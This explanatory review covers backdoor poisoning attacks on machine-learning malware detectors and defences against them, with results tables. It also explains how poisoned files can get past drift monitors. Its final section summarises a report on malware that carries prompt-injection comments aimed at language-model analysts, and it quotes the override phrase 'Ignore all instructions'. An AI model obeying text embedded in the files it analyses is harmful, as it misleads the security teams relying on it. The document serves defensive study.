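Suitable files may be scarce, and an attacker needs to know the detector's features to find them. In *RAMP*, published in September, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make such files instead. They search for bytes that make the detector more suspicious of a harmless program, add them in places that should not affect how it runs, and then add the trigger. Evasion attackers do the reverse, altering malware to look harmless.

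The RAMP paper tests its method on 40,000 real Windows files and two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 320 files, the trigger alone succeeded 5.5% of the time against a network called MalConv. RAMP raised this to 73.0% or 65.4%, depending on where it put the extra bytes. Both figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points, and are well below the success rate of over 90% that the paper reports in its summary of results. Against the second network, MalConvGCG, RAMP raised success only from 9.6% to about 14%. With a stronger trigger from earlier work, RAMP reached over 99% on that network too. Clean accuracy fell by at most about a third of a point in the five-run tests.

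The researchers checked that 1,000 files of each type still had a valid structure, but did not run them. They also sent 100 files of each type to VirusTotal, where an average of about 0.5 engines flagged each file. At least five engines flagged 1% of the files, so nearly all would keep a harmless label under a five-engine rule. A stricter rule would exclude more of them, such as the one used for the *Jigsaw Puzzle* dataset, which counts an app as harmless only if no engine flags it.

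RAMP also needs the detector's numerical scores. Its search tries up to 1,000 versions of each program, so preparing 320 files could take 320,000 queries. A company that limited queries or returned only verdicts would make the attack harder, although the researchers did not test this.

Three defences did little against RAMP. STRIP missed every triggered file. Fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate on MalConv from 95.4% to 88.6%. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training examples that a network learns unusually easily, so it is poorly suited to RAMP, which makes its poisoned files hard to learn. The defence found none of the 320 poisoned files and ruined the detector's accuracy.

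### Monitors for unusual files

Malware and ordinary software both change over time, so companies can use drift detectors to find new files that differ from the training data. A person then inspects the most unusual ones. Malware carrying a backdoor trigger has to be misclassified by the malware detector and avoid this inspection.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, an August study, tested two such monitors on feature vectors from Windows programs and Android apps. In most tests, the company inspected the 500 most unusual files out of roughly 6,200 or 4,100 new ones. One monitor, CADE, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and compares its distance d from the centre of a class with the median distance m in the training data:

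|d − m| / (b·m),

where b is a constant. A file is unusual if this score is high for both the harmless and the malicious class. The other monitor, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful against the detector and monitor together. CADE's network has to reconstruct each file from its compressed form. If many poisoned files crowd around the harmless centre, the network has to spread them out to tell them apart, and triggered malware moves away with them. In one test on Windows files, the average distance of triggered malware from the harmless centre roughly doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network, the distance stayed about the same, so defenders can't count on this effect.

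The monitors do not keep poisoned files out of the training data, either. In this study, the company retrains on the files that the monitor rates as most unusual, after a person has confirmed their labels. Looking unusual therefore helps the poisoned files get selected, and they pass the label check because they really are harmless. Yang and colleagues assume the best case for the attack, in which every file added in retraining comes from the attacker.

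Much of the attack's success again comes from evasion. With the largest trigger, between 95.6% and 100% of triggered Windows malware fooled a detector trained without poisoned files. When the training set included 1,000 poisoned files, nearly 3% of the total, the range was 91.3% to 100%. Poisoning helped more when the trigger was small. On Android apps, it raised the success rate against the detector alone from about 72% to about 87%.

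### The cost of false alarms

A defence that slightly lowers accuracy may be acceptable for an image classifier, but for a malware detector, what matters is how many harmless files it flags once the defence is in place. A false alarm can block a program that a customer needs, as happened to Microsoft's customers in 2013, and someone usually has to investigate the alarm quickly.

Harmless files also usually far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a company scans a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, the company gets 10,000 more false alarms, or ten for every piece of malware. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that this rules out certified defences, because they reduce accuracy too much.

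Trusted data is also expensive, because experts have to analyse files to check that nobody has tampered with them. Severi and colleagues tried Selective Amnesia, a repair method from image research, on a detector of malicious network traffic. Using clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%.

### Cleaning the training data

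The proposed defence needs no trusted data and works with any type of detector. It assumes that the poison is among the files labelled harmless and that the trigger uses important features. The defender first trains a decision tree to find these features (16 for EMBER), then groups the files labelled harmless by their values for those features. Files with the same trigger should end up in the same few small groups.

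The defender then has to work out which groups are poisoned:

1. Assume that the largest group is clean, and train a detector on it together with all the malware.
2. Measure the detector's average error on every other group.
3. Add the 5% of groups with the lowest error to the clean set, retrain and measure again.
4. Stop when the clean set contains 80% of the groups.

Suppose the detector gives files in one group a 90% chance of being harmless and files in another a 20% chance. With the usual loss, −log p, the losses are 0.11 and 1.61, so the first group joins the clean set much sooner. Poisoned groups tend to stay near the end of the queue because the detector has not yet learned to associate the trigger with harmless files.

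A refined version flags groups whose error, once the detector trains on them, drops by over two standard deviations more than the average change, instead of automatically rejecting the last 20%. (The rule as printed has the wrong sign and would flag nearly every group.) The defender can discard the flagged groups or "patch" them by replacing the values of important features with values from clean files.

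The table shows results for the refined version with LightGBM on a tenth of EMBER. The first two rows are averages over triggers with rare values and triggers with neutral values.

| Trigger and poisoning rate | Success, no defence | Success, discard | Success, patch | False positives, discard | False positives, patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare or neutral, 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% | 2.08% | 1.68% |
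| Rare or neutral, 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% | 2.12% | 1.67% |
| Blended, 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% | 2.29% | 1.76% |
| Blended, 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% | 2.22% | 1.84% |

Discarding worked well even against the blended trigger, which the 2021 filters could not isolate. At a 4% poisoning rate, it cut that trigger's success rate from 49.0% to 1.5%. Patching produced fewer false alarms, but it made the blended attack more successful than it was with no defence. One possible reason is that a random mixture of ordinary values trains the detector to accept strange combinations.

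The comparison does not include a false positive rate for an undefended detector. Patching keeps every file in the training set, so its rate can serve as a rough baseline. Discarding files raises the false positive rate by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points over that baseline, or 4,000 to 5,000 more false alarms per million harmless files.

An attacker who knew about this defence could mix important features with unimportant ones, so that the poisoned files no longer fall into the same groups. Severi and colleagues expect this would also weaken the attack, but they did not test it. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method isolates poison more easily when it resembles malware, as in the 2026 attacks. It might, because a detector trained without such poison should make large errors on it.

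### Repairing a finished detector

A company that buys a detector may have no access to its training data. PBP, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, repairs a trained neural network using a small set of trusted files. It relies on the observation that some neurons respond very differently to malware with the trigger than to the same malware without it.

The first step is to find these neurons without knowing the trigger. The defender trains a new network from scratch on the trusted files and pushes its internal activity towards that of the suspect network, by minimising

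ordinary loss + α · Σ ( ‖μ − μ′‖ + ‖v − v′‖ ).

The sum is over the layers. μ and v are the average and variance of a layer's activity in the suspect network, μ′ and v′ are the same quantities in the new network, and α is a small constant. The defender marks the 5% of the network with the largest gradients, since these parts probably matter most for imitating the suspect network.

The second step adds random noise to the suspect network and trains it further on the trusted files. In every other round, the method reverses the updates to the marked parts. If ordinary training would lower a weight from 0.50 to 0.48, the reversed update raises it to 0.52. The ordinary rounds help the network stay accurate.

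The table shows results with a trusted set equal to 10% of the training data. The blended attack is on EMBER, and the selective attack protects one Android family.

| Attack and poisoning rate | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended, 0.5% | 99.2% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Blended, 5% | 99.4% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Selective, 0.5% | 82.9% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
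| Selective, 1% | 99.9% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Selective, 5% | 99.7% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Five other fine-tuning methods left the blended attack's success rate above 99%. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 100% to almost zero, but that is true only of some tests on the selective attack. The result on the blended trigger is better than it looks, because even a clean network missed 70.2% of that malware. PBP therefore does more than undo the poisoning, as it also makes the network more likely to flag files as malware in general, which explains the lost accuracy.

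Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to harmless files that the repaired detector flags as malware, but they do not report a false positive rate. Half of the EMBER test files are harmless, so if every new error is a false alarm, a 2.5-point drop in accuracy means that the detector flags about an additional 5% of the harmless files, or roughly 50,000 per million. On the Android data, where 90% of the apps are harmless, the same calculation gives a rise of about two points in the false positive rate.

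The method can work with a trusted set of only 1% (983 Android apps), but accuracy then fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. Training the repaired network a little longer on the trusted files recovers some of the lost accuracy. In the best case, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.2%, but the attack's success rate also rose, from 3.8% to 5.7%.

The trusted files also have to be varied. With malware from only three families, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, while using about 30 families cut its success rate to 0.6%. The researchers did not test what happens if some of the trusted files are poisoned, or if an attacker designs a trigger to survive the repair.

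### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

Security teams increasingly give the text they extract from a suspicious file to a language model and ask what the file does. Some malware now contains messages written for that model. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an October report from the security group Cisco Talos, describes 84 such samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

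The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment, addressed to AI systems, that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment in nine unrelated scripts by at least four attackers.

This is evasion and requires no poisoned training data. It works because a language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together and may mistake one for the other. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The messages are easier to find than a trigger hidden in a detector's weights, because they have to be in plain text for the model to read them. Fetterman recommends building analysis tools that treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as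 an instruction.
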